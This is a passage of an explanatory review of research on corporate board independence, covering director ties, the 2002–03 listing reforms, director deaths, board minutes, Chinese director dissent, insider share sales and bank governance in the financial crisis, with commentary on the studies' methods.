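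Cai and colleagues also found that a chief executive was less likely to lose his job over poor share returns when the company gave to the charities of three or more independent directors. As with pay, financial reporting was worse only when the company gave to the charities of directors responsible for overseeing it, in this case the chair or several members of the audit committee.

Companies were more likely to give to the charities of directors who had served longer than the chief executive. Coles and colleagues regard these directors as the effective monitors because they don't owe him their seats. Perhaps chief executives use donations to win over directors they didn't appoint, or perhaps long-serving directors have had more time to ask for money. Either way, a director who joined the board before the chief executive may still have a reason to please him.

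### When a friendly board helps

The case against ties is weaker when a chief executive needs advice. In *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, Schmidt (2015) used social ties between the chief executive and the board to test whether less independent boards are sometimes better for shareholders. Buyers with more ties had higher returns around the announcement of an acquisition when advice was likely to be especially valuable, but lower returns when the need for monitoring was high, as one would expect from Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards.

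Schmidt's results are compatible with the average loss that Fracassi and Tate found. If ties added one percentage point to returns in the 40% of deals where advice matters most and subtracted two points in the other 60%, the average effect would be a loss of 0.8 points. A rule against all connected directors would then improve the average but lower returns in the 40% of deals where ties help.

It is still hard to be sure that advice causes the gains. A chief executive with many contacts may both hear about better deals and know more of his directors. But that would not explain why the same ties are associated with lower returns when monitoring is more important.

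### Ties among the executives

Directors depend on executives for much of what they know, so the chief executive's relationships with his subordinates matter too. *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (Kim and Lu, 2016) examined companies that new rules had forced to make their boards more independent. Afterwards, chief executives at these companies had appointed more of the other top executives and had more existing social ties to them. This didn't happen at companies where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors increased. Kim and Lu concluded that connections to executives and connections to independent directors substitute for each other.

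A chief executive who loses allies on the board may appoint allies as executives. He may do this to resist oversight, because a finance chief who owes him the job is less likely to tell the directors about a problem, or to get trusted advice that the board no longer provides. Kim and Lu found that closer ties among executives were associated with better operating performance only at companies that outsiders find hard to understand. The executives at those companies may well work better together, but outside directors there also have the most trouble checking what they are told.

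## Natural experiments: rule changes, deaths and distractions

The exchange rules of 2002–03 forced the companies in Kim and Lu's study to change their boards. Many other companies already complied, so researchers can subtract the change at those companies from the change at the affected ones. Fracassi and Tate similarly compared departures of connected and unconnected directors.

Suppose average pay falls from $5 million to $4.8 million at the affected companies and rises from $5 million to $5.4 million at the others. The estimated effect is a cut of $0.6 million, which is the $0.2 million fall plus the $0.4 million rise that the affected companies missed. The two groups can start from different levels of pay, because the method uses only the changes.

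The method assumes that pay would have changed equally in both groups without the rules. If the affected companies had paid their executives more in share options, a stock market crash would have reduced their pay more, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to independent directors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also imposed new duties in the same years, which may have cost some companies more than others. If companies that already complied also added independent directors because their investors wanted them, the estimated effect will be too small. Researchers can check whether pay in the two groups moved in parallel before the rules, but this doesn't guarantee that it would have continued to.

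A more mundane danger is that an average can depend on one or two extreme companies.

### Did the rules cut chief executives' pay?

Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, found that chief executives' pay fell significantly, by about 17%, at companies more affected by the rules, relative to less affected ones. They adjusted for company size, performance, industry trends and fixed differences between companies. In their 2006 draft, they had estimated a cut of 20% to 25% and attributed it to smaller option grants.

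The cut was largest at companies that had no large outside shareholder on the board, or whose institutional investors held small, scattered stakes. That makes sense if independent directors do a job that large shareholders do at other companies. The study looked like good evidence for Bebchuk and Fried's view that weak boards overpay, and that a formal rule could reduce the overpayment.

Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the same data and method and found that two of the 865 companies accounted for 74% of the effect. Their 2010 post about the paper identified the two as Apple and Fossil. Steve Jobs's total pay at Apple fell from $600 million in 2000 to $1 a year in 2004 and 2005, and the pay of Fossil's chief executive, Kosta Kartsotis, fell from $255,000 to nearly zero in 2005.

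Two companies can matter this much because researchers usually measure pay by its logarithm. This makes a cut from $10 million to $9 million count the same as one from $1 million to $900,000, but the logarithm falls without limit as pay approaches zero. A cut from $600 million to $1 lowers the natural logarithm by 20.2. In a group of 100 companies where no one else's pay changed, that one cut would lower the average logarithm by 0.2, which looks like an 18% pay cut across the group.

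Excluding these two pay cuts seems reasonable because neither looks like the work of a stricter board, though removing awkward cases after seeing a result is normally bad practice. Kartsotis asked for his own cut, and he and his brother owned about 30% of Fossil. Jobs's option grant from 2000 turned out to be worthless, while the shares he held gained $465 million in value from 2003 to 2005. A general effect of independent directors should also still appear without 12 of the 5,190 annual observations, but the estimated cut falls to only 4% or 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chhaochharia and Grinstein don't appear to have published a reply.

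Guthrie and colleagues also found that pay rose at companies whose pay committees had not been fully independent before the rules, compared with companies that already complied. The increase was greatest where large shareholders had seats on the board or institutional ownership was concentrated. This counts against the idea that independent directors hold down excessive pay, because independent directors should have had the most support at those companies.

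The exchange rules no longer provide good evidence that independent directors reduce pay, but this is less of a problem for the idea that they monitor management. A chief executive who faces a stricter board, and so a greater risk of dismissal, might demand more money in return. Pay alone can't show whether a committee gave in to the chief executive or compensated them for the extra risk.

### When information is cheap

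Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the same reforms to study company performance. As they expected, the effect of independent directors depended on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company. Adding such directors improved performance where information was easy to acquire and worsened it where information was hard to acquire.

They couldn't observe what directors knew, so they used the forecasts of stock analysts, who are also outsiders trying to understand the company. Their index of information cost combines three measures:

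- how many analysts published forecasts for the company, adjusted for its size
- how far the average forecast of earnings was from the actual figure, relative to the company's assets
- how much the analysts disagreed with one another

They ranked companies on each measure and averaged the ranks. A company has a high information cost if few analysts follow it and their earnings forecasts are inaccurate.

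The method details and effect sizes come from Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft, and the published sizes may differ. The draft covers 2,897 US companies from 1996 to 2005 and focuses on changes between 2000 and 2005. In 2000, 36% of the companies lacked the fully independent audit committee that Sarbanes-Oxley later required. By 2005, these companies had raised the independent share of their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others had, or roughly one seat on a board of ten.

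The researchers used a two-step method called instrumental variables. They first predicted each company's change in board independence from whether it had complied in 2000. They then used the predicted change, not the actual one, to explain performance:

$$\Delta V = \beta\,\Delta I + \gamma\,(\Delta I \times C) + \dots$$

$V$ is performance, $I$ is the independent share of the board and $C$ is information cost, which runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The prediction leaves out changes a company made for its own reasons, such as replacing directors after a bad year. If $\gamma$ is negative, independent directors help less as information cost rises.

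They estimated these effects for a ten-percentage-point increase in independence:

| Change from 2000 to 2005 | Low information cost | High information cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return on assets | Up 2.9 points | Down 3.9 points |
| Tobin's Q | Up 19% | Down 31% |
| Total share return | Up 88 points | Down 69 points |

All six effects were statistically significant. When the researchers ignored information cost, they found no reliable effect on performance, because the gains at some companies offset the losses at others.

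The estimates imply that one more independent director on a board of ten adds 88 percentage points to shareholders' returns over five years, which is not believable. Without the instrumental variables, the estimated gain in return on assets at low-cost companies was only about a sixth as large. That is more reasonable, but dropping the instruments brings back the problem of endogeneity.

The equation itself may be part of the problem, because it includes information cost only in combination with the change in independence. Independence was rising nearly everywhere, so if companies that are hard to forecast did worse in those years for some other reason, such as the collapse in technology shares, some of their bad results would show up as an effect of independent directors. The method also relies on late compliance affecting performance only through the make-up of the board, but late compliers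 may have had more to change in their accounting too.

The direction of the results is more credible. Eight of nine pairings of one information measure with one performance measure gave a significant result with the same sign. The pattern was weaker but still appeared when the researchers classified companies by whether they had a majority of independent directors.

If the direction of the effects is right, the near-zero average correlation in older studies could reflect real benefits and real harm cancelling out. Directors who approved everything would be unlikely to make a company much worse, so perhaps badly informed directors do intervene and make mistakes. The company may also suffer from losing the insiders they replaced.

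The gains at companies with low information costs also count against the theory that every company already had the board it needed. Companies seem to have taken information costs into account, but only slightly. In 1996, the independent share of the board was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies with low information costs than at companies with high costs. By 2005, a uniform rule had helped narrow that gap to 2 points.

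### How companies adapted

A company that has to accept more independent directors can change other things in response. In Kim and Lu's study, for example, chief executives gained closer ties to their top executives. The study's main measure of these ties is the fraction of the top four executives below the chief executive whom he appointed during his tenure. This is like co-option, but for executives instead of directors.

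Most of the executives who dropped out of the top four stayed with the company, so the rise did not require mass dismissals. The chief executive's new appointees took higher positions. When a board removed inside directors to make room for independent ones, it mostly kept those whom the current chief executive had appointed as executives.

Kim and Lu tried to rule out other causes. The affected and compliant companies had moved in parallel before the rules. They also looked at companies with a controlling shareholder, which were exempt from the independent-majority rule but still subject to Sarbanes-Oxley, and concluded that the Act was not responsible.

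Their conclusion that ties to directors and ties to executives are substitutes has weaker support. It depends on a comparison between companies where the chief executive's ties to directors increased and companies where they didn't, and the companies' own choice of directors determined which group they were in.

Executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive may tell directors less. Kim and Lu cite their research with Khanna, in which chief executives who had appointed more of their top executives were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to get caught. A board could therefore become more independent formally while getting worse information.

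*The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015), a very preliminary paper, describes another change that may have had this effect. It uses data on board committees at between 1,500 and 5,000 US companies a year from 1996 to 2010, excluding financial companies and utilities. It measures work in director-meetings, counting one for each director scheduled to attend a meeting. A ten-member board that meets seven times a year accounts for 70. If its three four-member committees meet eight, five and four times, they add 68, so committees would do 49% of the board's work by this measure.

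The actual share rose from 36% before Sarbanes-Oxley to 47% afterwards. In the S&P 1500 it reached 52%, and the percentage of committee activity with no insiders present rose from 21% to 41%. Total meetings also increased, mainly because monitoring committees met more often, so independent directors were working harder.

Adams and colleagues found that companies with more active boards had lower Tobin's Q, particularly where committees did more of the work and independent directors spent less time with insiders. Directors also meet more when a company is in trouble, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers therefore predicted each board's activity from how often its members had met on other companies' boards, and still found the negative relation. But the study can't fully rule out that struggling companies deliberately recruited directors with a record of hard work.

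The study doesn't establish that committees should have insiders on them. It counts a ten-minute call and a full-day meeting equally, and it measures company value rather than whether a committee found problems. A committee could be good at finding accounting errors, as the research on misconduct suggests, and still leave the rest of the board less well informed.

### Which companies the rule studies describe

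All these studies estimate what happened over a few years at companies that had to change. Most companies did not have to, since about 76% of those in Duchin and colleagues' data already had an independent majority in 2000. By 2005, 94% had one. We can't learn much from the companies that had to change about those that had chosen independent boards voluntarily, or about what happens when a board goes from 80% to 90% independent.

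The timing may also have affected the results. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the exchange rules in 2003, so performance data that end in 2005 cover directors who were still learning about the company. More than a third of companies needed to change their boards or audit committees at about the same time, and some probably appointed people they would otherwise have passed over. Both problems would make independent directors look less useful than they are in normal times. But a new director may be most skeptical in her first two years, before she has got to know everyone.

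The directors companies added to comply were also all co-opted. If co-opted directors monitor less, the reforms tested a weak form of independence. A rule requiring directors whom the chief executive had no part in choosing might have had a different effect.

### Share prices after sudden deaths

Deaths avoid some of these problems because they remove a director whom the company had chosen and would have kept. The death has to be sudden, because if a director has been ill for a year, investors will already have allowed for the loss and the board may have a successor ready.

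Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied share prices after sudden deaths of directors in the US from 1994 to 2007. Of the 229 deaths, 108 were of independent directors, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died. The average company was worth $4 billion, so this meant a loss of about $35 million.

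Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen reported in a 2008 draft that share prices did not react significantly to the deaths of inside or affiliated directors. Investors therefore seem to value independent directors in particular. In a 2009 conference abstract of the study, they added that prices fell less when the independent director was older, had served for a long time or had joined under the current chief executive, as they would expect if investors value independence. The result for directors who joined under the current chief executive is useful support for the idea behind co-option, because it doesn't rely on dismissals or pay.

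A fall of 0.85% is small compared with ordinary movements in share prices. Suppose a company's return over the days around a death typically varies by 4% for unrelated reasons. The average for 108 deaths then has a standard error of about 0.4%, so the fall is just over two standard errors from zero. The effect is probably real, but its true size could easily be 50% smaller or larger than the estimate.

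The fall in share price is also an imperfect estimate of what independence is worth. Investors know that the board will probably appoint another independent director, so the price should fall only by the cost of the vacancy and by however much worse they expect the replacement to be. That would understate the value of having independent directors. But the fall also includes the value of any advice, contacts or expertise the company lost, which have nothing to do with monitoring.

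To separate independence from ability, the researchers looked at directors who were independent on some of their boards but not others. A director's skill is roughly the same on every board, so a difference in how share prices react should come from his position. *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports an estimated loss of about 5%, based on only 30 directors.

At the average company 5% would be $200 million, which is a lot for one part-time director. The comparison may partly reflect investors' views of insiders. Suppose a man is an independent director at one company and an entrenched founder at another. If he dies, the share price might fall 1% at the first company and rise 4% at the second, because investors expect better management there. The difference is 5 percentage points, but most of it is unrelated to the value of independent directors. Graham and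 colleagues found price increases of this kind after the deaths of founders and long-serving chief executives.

A director's death can also affect a company through the chief executive's state of mind. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, describes research from Rice University on 296 deaths of independent directors at large US companies between 2002 and 2012. After a death, companies made almost 4% fewer acquisitions, and smaller ones, than companies where no independent director had died. The researchers suggest that the death reminds the chief executive of his own mortality.

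This matters little for share prices over a few days, since investors are unlikely to foresee it. It matters more for Fracassi and Tate, who found that company value rose over the two years after connected directors died or retired. A friend's death presumably affects a chief executive more than a near stranger's. If he then makes fewer bad acquisitions, value could rise even though the friend had been a good monitor.

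### Directors who are busy elsewhere

When a director sits on two boards and one of the companies has a crisis, the other company gets less of her attention. Its board keeps the same members and independence ratio, so researchers can study directors' behavior separately from the board's composition. Falato and colleagues (2014) and Masulis and Zhang (2019) used this approach.

Ronald Masulis describes this research in an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). Company performance declined significantly when independent directors were distracted by events at another board, but not when affiliated directors were distracted.

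Performance did not decline at companies that shared an affiliated director with the company in crisis. This answers the objection that, because directors often sit on boards in related industries, the event that caused the crisis might have hurt the independent directors' other companies directly. Such an event should also have hurt the companies that shared an affiliated director.

These declines in performance when independent directors are distracted are hard to explain if the directors contribute nothing. However, the company may be missing their advice as much as their scrutiny, and a decline in performance can't show which. Masulis also reports that boards became less diligent when institutional investors were distracted by large changes elsewhere in their portfolios. This is closer to evidence about monitoring, and it suggests that how closely directors monitor executives depends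 partly on how much attention investors pay to the board.

### A favorable review

Masulis's article is the most favorable recent reading of the causal research. He argues that older studies suffered from serious endogeneity, and that newer ones with better methods find that independent boards give managers better incentives and make shareholders richer. He credits independent boards with more accurate financial statements, pay more closely tied to performance, and greater willingness to dismiss poorly performing chief executives. He also reports that studies of reforms in other countries find that more independent boards and audit committees raise share values.

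He also describes research finding that companies perform better and make more profitable acquisitions when executives on their board also serve as independent directors at another company. No independence test would count these executives as independent at their own companies, but the outside post may give them some standing apart from the chief executive and so make them more willing to disagree with him.

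The article reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers can't tell from it whether they are large enough to matter. It also omits the dispute over pay and the finding that independent directors can do harm where information is hard to obtain. Masulis does accept that the usual definition overstates how independent boards are. He also accepts that independent directors can be less effective if they have social ties to the chief executive, have too many other commitments or are over 65.

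*Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors*, a 2021 thesis, is more cautious. It calls the direct evidence on whether shareholders benefit when rules require or recommend independent boards "scant", although it treats Nguyen and Nielsen's study as a notable contribution. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Studies of deaths and distractions concern directors whom companies had already chosen, and suggest that those directors are worth having. A rule makes other companies find more people who meet the same definition, and the studies of the 2002–03 reforms give much less reason to expect those people to be as useful.

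## Direct records and experiments: minutes, votes, share trades and laboratory studies

Studies of rule changes and directors' deaths show what happened to companies after their boards changed, but not what the directors did. A few researchers have obtained records of directors' behavior, such as what they said in meetings, how they voted and when they sold their shares. Others have run experiments, which let the researchers control the conditions.

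### Minutes of board meetings

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake (*What do Boards Really Do?*, working paper 2011, journal version 2013). The minutes record what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and classified 2,459 decisions and updates by topic and by how the board responded.

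The boards rarely refused anything. They rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9% of decisions and accepted only part of it in another 1.5%, or roughly 30 decisions in all. (In the paper's abstract, 3.3% is how often boards disagreed with the chief executive, but in the text it is the share of decisions that weren't unanimous.) Refusals were rarer on business matters (1%) than on personnel and benefits (4.5%). Management presented the boards with a single option 99% of the time.

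Directors did more before the vote. At the average company, they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative, such as changing a proposal, on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or declined to follow the chief executive. Requests for information ranged from 1% of issues at one company to 21% at another.

Two of the companies proposed expensive early retirement plans. At one, a director asked about costs, the chief executive gave a total without explaining his assumptions, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At the other, the chief executive provided a detailed breakdown, but the directors also wanted to know who would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers, so a voting record would show only that both boards approved.

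The minutes also show directors giving way. Two boards thought the annual budget was much too high. One made the chief executive write a new one with large cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget as proposed.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's conclusion that boards spend most of their time monitoring is too strong, because it depends on how they classed 67% of the issues as supervisory. That category includes audits and financial reports, along with approving the minutes of the last meeting and choosing someone to chair the current one. It leaves out hiring and firing executives, which they count as managerial. The figures for requests and refusals are better evidence, though they give every issue equal weight, and one of the paper's examples of a major initiative is a board that spent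 two meetings on which employees should get company cars.

The minutes are especially useful on dismissals. Four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced out someone who appeared to leave voluntarily. One chief executive was good at starting projects but poor at running the company. The operating figures became so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. Several directors told him privately that he wasn't the right person, and he found a good job elsewhere. The company announced only that he had accepted a new position, so studies that rely on public announcements would miss this act of monitoring. But the board took many months to remove him, and he had been able to withhold the figures.

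These boards differ from the US boards in most of the research. Government ministers appoint the directors, who earn between $185 and $350 a meeting. The chief executive attends nearly every meeting but can't be a board member. Agreeing with him would therefore have done little to help directors keep their seats. They may instead have agreed because they trusted him, lacked the information to object, or disliked confrontation. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active, but Bebchuk and Fried's argument about renomination suggests they might be less active, because they have more to lose.

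Minutes omit conversations outside the boardroom, where directors may raise their most serious objections. They also don't show whether directors received all the information they asked for. The main figures describe whole boards, so we can't tell from them whether independent directors questioned management more than other directors did.

### How rarely Chinese directors dissent

Votes allow researchers to compare individual directors. These votes are private in most countries, but since 2004 listed companies in China have had to disclose when an independent director dissents, along with the director's name and reasons. At least a third of a listed company's board there must be independent, and an independent director can serve at most two three-year terms at a company.

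Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every disclosed dissent at companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2004 to 2012. They counted abstentions as well as votes against, because a proposal needs the support of a majority of the board and an abstention doesn't help it pass. They found 859 contested proposals at 609 meetings, which were about 0.6% of all meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented at all in the nine years. A 2004 survey the paper cites found that boards considered an average of 3.6 proposals per meeting. At that rate, independent directors dissented on about one proposal in 400.

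Such a low rate could mean that directors defer to management or that they settle their objections before the vote. A simple equation shows why the rate alone can't distinguish between these:

$$D = q\,(1-s)\,(1-h)$$

Here $D$ is the share of proposals on which a director dissents, $q$ is the share a director objects to, $s$ is the share of those objections that the board settles before the vote, and $h$ is the share of the remaining objections that directors drop when they vote. Suppose directors object to 10% of proposals. If the board settles 97.5% of the objections and directors drop none of the rest, they dissent on 0.25% of proposals. The rate is the same if the board settles none and directors drop 97.5%. Management can also lower $q$ by not making proposals that it expects directors to oppose. That would be the most effective form of monitoring, but it would leave no record.

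The Israeli minutes contain examples of both processes. The second board's questions about early retirement were objections that got settled, while the board that gave way on the budget suppressed its objections. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found that directors often disagreed during discussion, but that the minority then voted with everyone else.

Dissent may also be unusually rare in China. Khanna and Ma (2013), in a summary of *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, suggest that China's rate of dissent is a lower bound for other countries, because a company that must publish any dissent will try harder to settle objections first. This is a conjecture, since few other countries have comparable data.

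### Who dissents

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\text{Dissent}_{ik} = \beta X_i + \alpha_k + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $X_i$ describes director $i$ and $\alpha_k$ is a separate constant for each proposal $k$. The constant absorbs everything that the directors have in common, including the company, the board and the quality of the proposal. This removes the main source of endogeneity in studies of boards. The drawback is that the comparison covers only the 721 proposals on which independent directors disagreed with one another. It can't explain why most boards have no dissent at all.

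On these proposals, the average chance that an independent director dissented was 34%. Several characteristics made a difference:

- A director in a first term was about five percentage points less likely to dissent than one in a second term.
- A director ten years older than another was 2.8 points less likely to dissent.
- Directors with more favorable or neutral press coverage, or more board seats, were more likely to dissent.
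- Lawyers were the most likely of any profession to dissent, and people who ran other companies were the least likely.
- Directors with a social tie to the company's chair, chief executive or owner were less likely to dissent.

All of these directors were formally independent. The result for social ties agrees with US research on friendships and shared careers, and it comes from votes instead of pay or company value. The result for profession may matter more in the United States than in China. Jiang and colleagues report that executives of other companies hold about half of independent seats in the US, compared with 14% in their sample.

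The difference between terms probably reflects renomination. A first-term director who gets on with management can serve another three years, whereas a second-term director has to leave. Second-term directors also know the company better, which could explain some of the difference, but industry experience didn't predict dissent when Jiang and colleagues added it to the regression. If companies tend to drop dissenters after one term, second-term directors should be more agreeable to begin with, so the estimate could understate the effect of renomination.

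Directors dissented more often at companies that were owed a lot of money by related businesses. Controlling shareholders often use such debts to take money out of a company. Directors dissented less often where the largest shareholder had a bigger stake or was the state. They therefore seem to object more where they have more reason to, but less where one shareholder has the most control over appointments.

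### When dissent happens

In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2013), Ma and Khanna found that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left the board. They were also more likely to dissent in the 60 days before either they or the chair left. Those 60-day periods made up 4% of independent directors' average tenure but contained 27% of the dissent, which implies a rate about nine times as high as at other times.

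The 2015 version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* interprets these results as evidence of reciprocity, in which directors feel indebted to the chair who offered them the seat and support that chair until the relationship ends. This is close to the reasoning behind co-option, except that in China the chair matters more than the chief executive.

Dissent in the final 60 days is weaker evidence than it looks. A director who discovers something alarming may vote against it and then resign, in which case the dissent leads to the departure. A scandal could cause both the dissent and the chair's exit. Directors also have less time to negotiate when someone is about to leave, so more objections may reach a vote even if directors are no braver.

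The results from after the appointing chair has left are more convincing, because the director can no longer negotiate with or offend that chair. Khanna and Ma also note that the Communist Party regularly moves the chairs of state-owned companies to other boards. Such a move is less likely to result from the problem the director objects to. It would still help to know whether new chairs make different proposals.

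The two Chinese studies may also measure slightly different things. Jiang and colleagues say that Ma and Khanna's work is based on non-binding opinions issued jointly by a company's independent directors, but Ma and Khanna say they analyze individual directors.

### What dissent achieves and what it costs

Dissent rarely stops a proposal. Jiang and colleagues found that 92% of contested proposals passed, partly because independent directors usually hold only a minority of seats. But disclosing the dissent warns people outside the company. News coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent, and its shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market over 21 days. Ma and Khanna found a smaller fall of 0.97%. Banks lent the company less afterwards, and regulators almost always opened an investigation. This kind of monitoring depends on publication,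 so a director whose dissent stayed private would have much less effect.

The studies disagree about dissenters' careers. Dissenters won another term at the same company 44.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for other directors in the sample, but Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more board seats at other companies. Regulators were also less likely to punish them if the company had broken the rules. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, and put the expected cost at more than 10% of annual income. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of China, concludes that vigilant directors get no reward in the long run.

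Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison group. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with directors on the same board who had approved the proposal. If the company then gets into trouble, the reputations of the directors who approved may suffer more. Suppose dissenters lose 10% of their other board seats and the directors who approved lose 30%. Dissent then appears to help a director's career, although a director at a quiet company who never objected to anything may have lost no seats.

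Directors also respond to the risk of punishment. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese independent directors voted against management more often after regulators penalized someone in their board network for negligence, and that the effect lasted a long time. A penalty at one company doesn't make another company's proposals worse, so directors probably gave some of their earlier approvals out of deference or lack of effort, not because the board had already settled their objections.

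### Selling shares before the bad news

Directors' share trades are public in the United States, and they may reveal what directors know. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun (2018), in *The Elusive Monitoring Function of Independent Directors*, studied trades at 131 companies that had paid at least $25 million to settle securities class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of shareholders who say a company misled them. The lawsuits date from 1996 to 2016, and each concerns a "class period", the time during which the company allegedly misled investors. Class periods lasted about 600 days on average.

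Avci and colleagues reasoned that a director who protects shareholders wouldn't be a heavy seller during that time. They measured the gain on each trade as

$$\text{gain} = \sum_t H\,(r_{i,t}-r_{m,t})$$

where $r_i$ is the return on the company's shares, $r_m$ is the return on the market, and $H$ is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. Someone who sells before the shares fall 20% behind the market therefore has a gain of 20%. They compared the class period with an equally long period just before it:

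| Group | Trades before the class period | Trades during it | Average gain 250 days after trades made during it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers | 4,656 | 6,747 | 35% |
| Top executives | 3,464 | 6,485 | 23% |
| Independent directors | 1,903 | 3,700 | 16% |

Independent directors nearly doubled their trading, as did top executives, and all the significant gains came from sales. Across US public companies from 1975 to 2017, independent directors gained about 4.1% on their trades over 250 days, and top executives gained 4.9%. Avci and colleagues conclude that management had co-opted the independent directors, so that they acted like executives instead of protecting shareholders.

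The gains don't establish this, because lawyers define the class period after the share price has collapsed. Suppose a share trades at $100 for two years, falls to $60 when the truth comes out, and those two years become the class period. A director who sells three months before the end to buy a house has the same 40% gain as one who has seen the real accounts. People also tend to sell more when the price is high, as it is when misleading accounts have inflated it. Heavy insider selling may help shareholders win a large settlement, which would make companies with a lot of it more likely to be in the sample.

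The timing of the gains suggests that independent directors knew less than executives. Top executives had a significant gain within 20 days of trading, while independent directors had no significant gain until about 200 days. Top executives also gained 44% on trades made after the class period, when the alleged deception had usually become public, so the measure must capture something besides secret knowledge of the deception.

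The paper counts people as independent if a trading database lists them simply as directors, which can include people who would fail the exchange test, such as a recently retired executive. It also reports a check on smaller settlements, but the figures are identical to those for large settlements after 2002, down to the number of trades. This looks like a mistake, so the check adds no evidence.

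Even trading on inside information wouldn't show how a director behaved in the boardroom. A director who objected to misleading accounts, lost the argument and then sold her shares would have monitored management, though the sale would be selfish and possibly illegal. A director who never sold may not have known that anything was wrong.

### Friendship and disclosure in an experiment

Records can't show what the same kind of director would have done without a friendship with the chief executive. Jacob Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, tested this by giving experienced company directors a hypothetical case. A chief executive wanted to cut research spending, which would help him earn a bonus but could harm the company later. The researchers varied whether the director in the case was his friend and whether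 the company had disclosed the friendship.

Directors in the role of a friend were willing to accept larger cuts, and disclosing the friendship made them even more willing. This may be because people feel freer to favor a friend once they have disclosed the friendship. If so, a rule that only requires disclosure could make directors more willing to make concessions to friends, including at AI developers.

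Because the researchers chose who played a friend, the result can't come from troubled companies attracting friendly boards, as it could in studies of real companies. But an imaginary friendship may be a poor substitute for a real one, and the participants decided alone, with no money or reputation at risk. In practice, disclosure also alerts shareholders and other directors, who may watch the friend more closely. The experiment is better evidence of how disclosure affects the friend than of how it affects the whole board.

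### Obedience and a dissenting peer

In *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance* (2004), the economist Randall Morck argued that directors can defer to a chief executive even without ties of friendship or money, because they see the chief executive as a legitimate authority and people tend to obey such authorities. His evidence came from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the person was an actor, but the volunteers didn't know this. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

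In another version, two more actors sat beside the volunteer and refused to go on partway through. Only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) then continued to the end, down from 65%. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody did. Morck suggested that independent directors could act as the dissenting peers, and a chair other than the chief executive as the rival authority. An independent director would then have influence beyond his or her own vote, because one person's objection could make it easier for others to object.

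The size of Milgram's effect probably doesn't carry over to boards. His volunteers spent an hour with a stranger and could see that someone was apparently suffering, while directors work with the same chief executive for years and the harm from a bad decision may be distant. The peers in his experiment were actors he had told to rebel. On a real board, someone has to be willing to dissent first, and in China that person was usually alone, with only one independent director dissenting on 597 of the 859 contested proposals.

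## Board oversight of risk and safety

Most research on boards measures pay, dismissals or company value. These measures may not show when a board lets its company injure customers or run a small risk of collapse. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a gamble that could bankrupt the company and hurt many other people may still look good to them. Disasters are also so rare that it is hard to tell careful boards from careless ones by their results. If a careless board has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careful board has half that, about 90% of careless boards and 95% of careful ones will go ten years without one.

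Better evidence comes from the banking crisis of 2007–08, when many banks suffered extreme losses at once, and from regulators' fines for harm to workers, customers and the environment.

### Banks in the financial crisis

By January 2008, the American bank Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers), while JP Morgan Chase, also American, had lost $1.3 billion. In Switzerland, UBS had lost $13.5 billion and Credit Suisse $1 billion. National conditions can't explain these gaps between banks from the same country. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) tested whether differences in governance could. It compared firms within the same country, using a sample of 296 banks, insurers and brokerages from 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets.

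Shares across the whole sample lost 29% on average between January 2007 and September 2008, and firms with more independent boards lost more. An independence ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with a further loss of about four percentage points. These firms also reported larger writedowns, which could mean that they had made worse investments or that they admitted their losses sooner. "Independent" here means only that the director was not an executive of the firm, so many of these directors might have failed a stock exchange's independence test.

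Erkens and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that outside directors had encouraged managers to take bigger risks for the sake of shareholders. Board independence had no detectable relation to a firm's estimated chance of default at the end of 2006 or to the volatility of its shares over the previous three years. Both were higher where institutional investors held more of the shares, so the measures could detect differences in risk.

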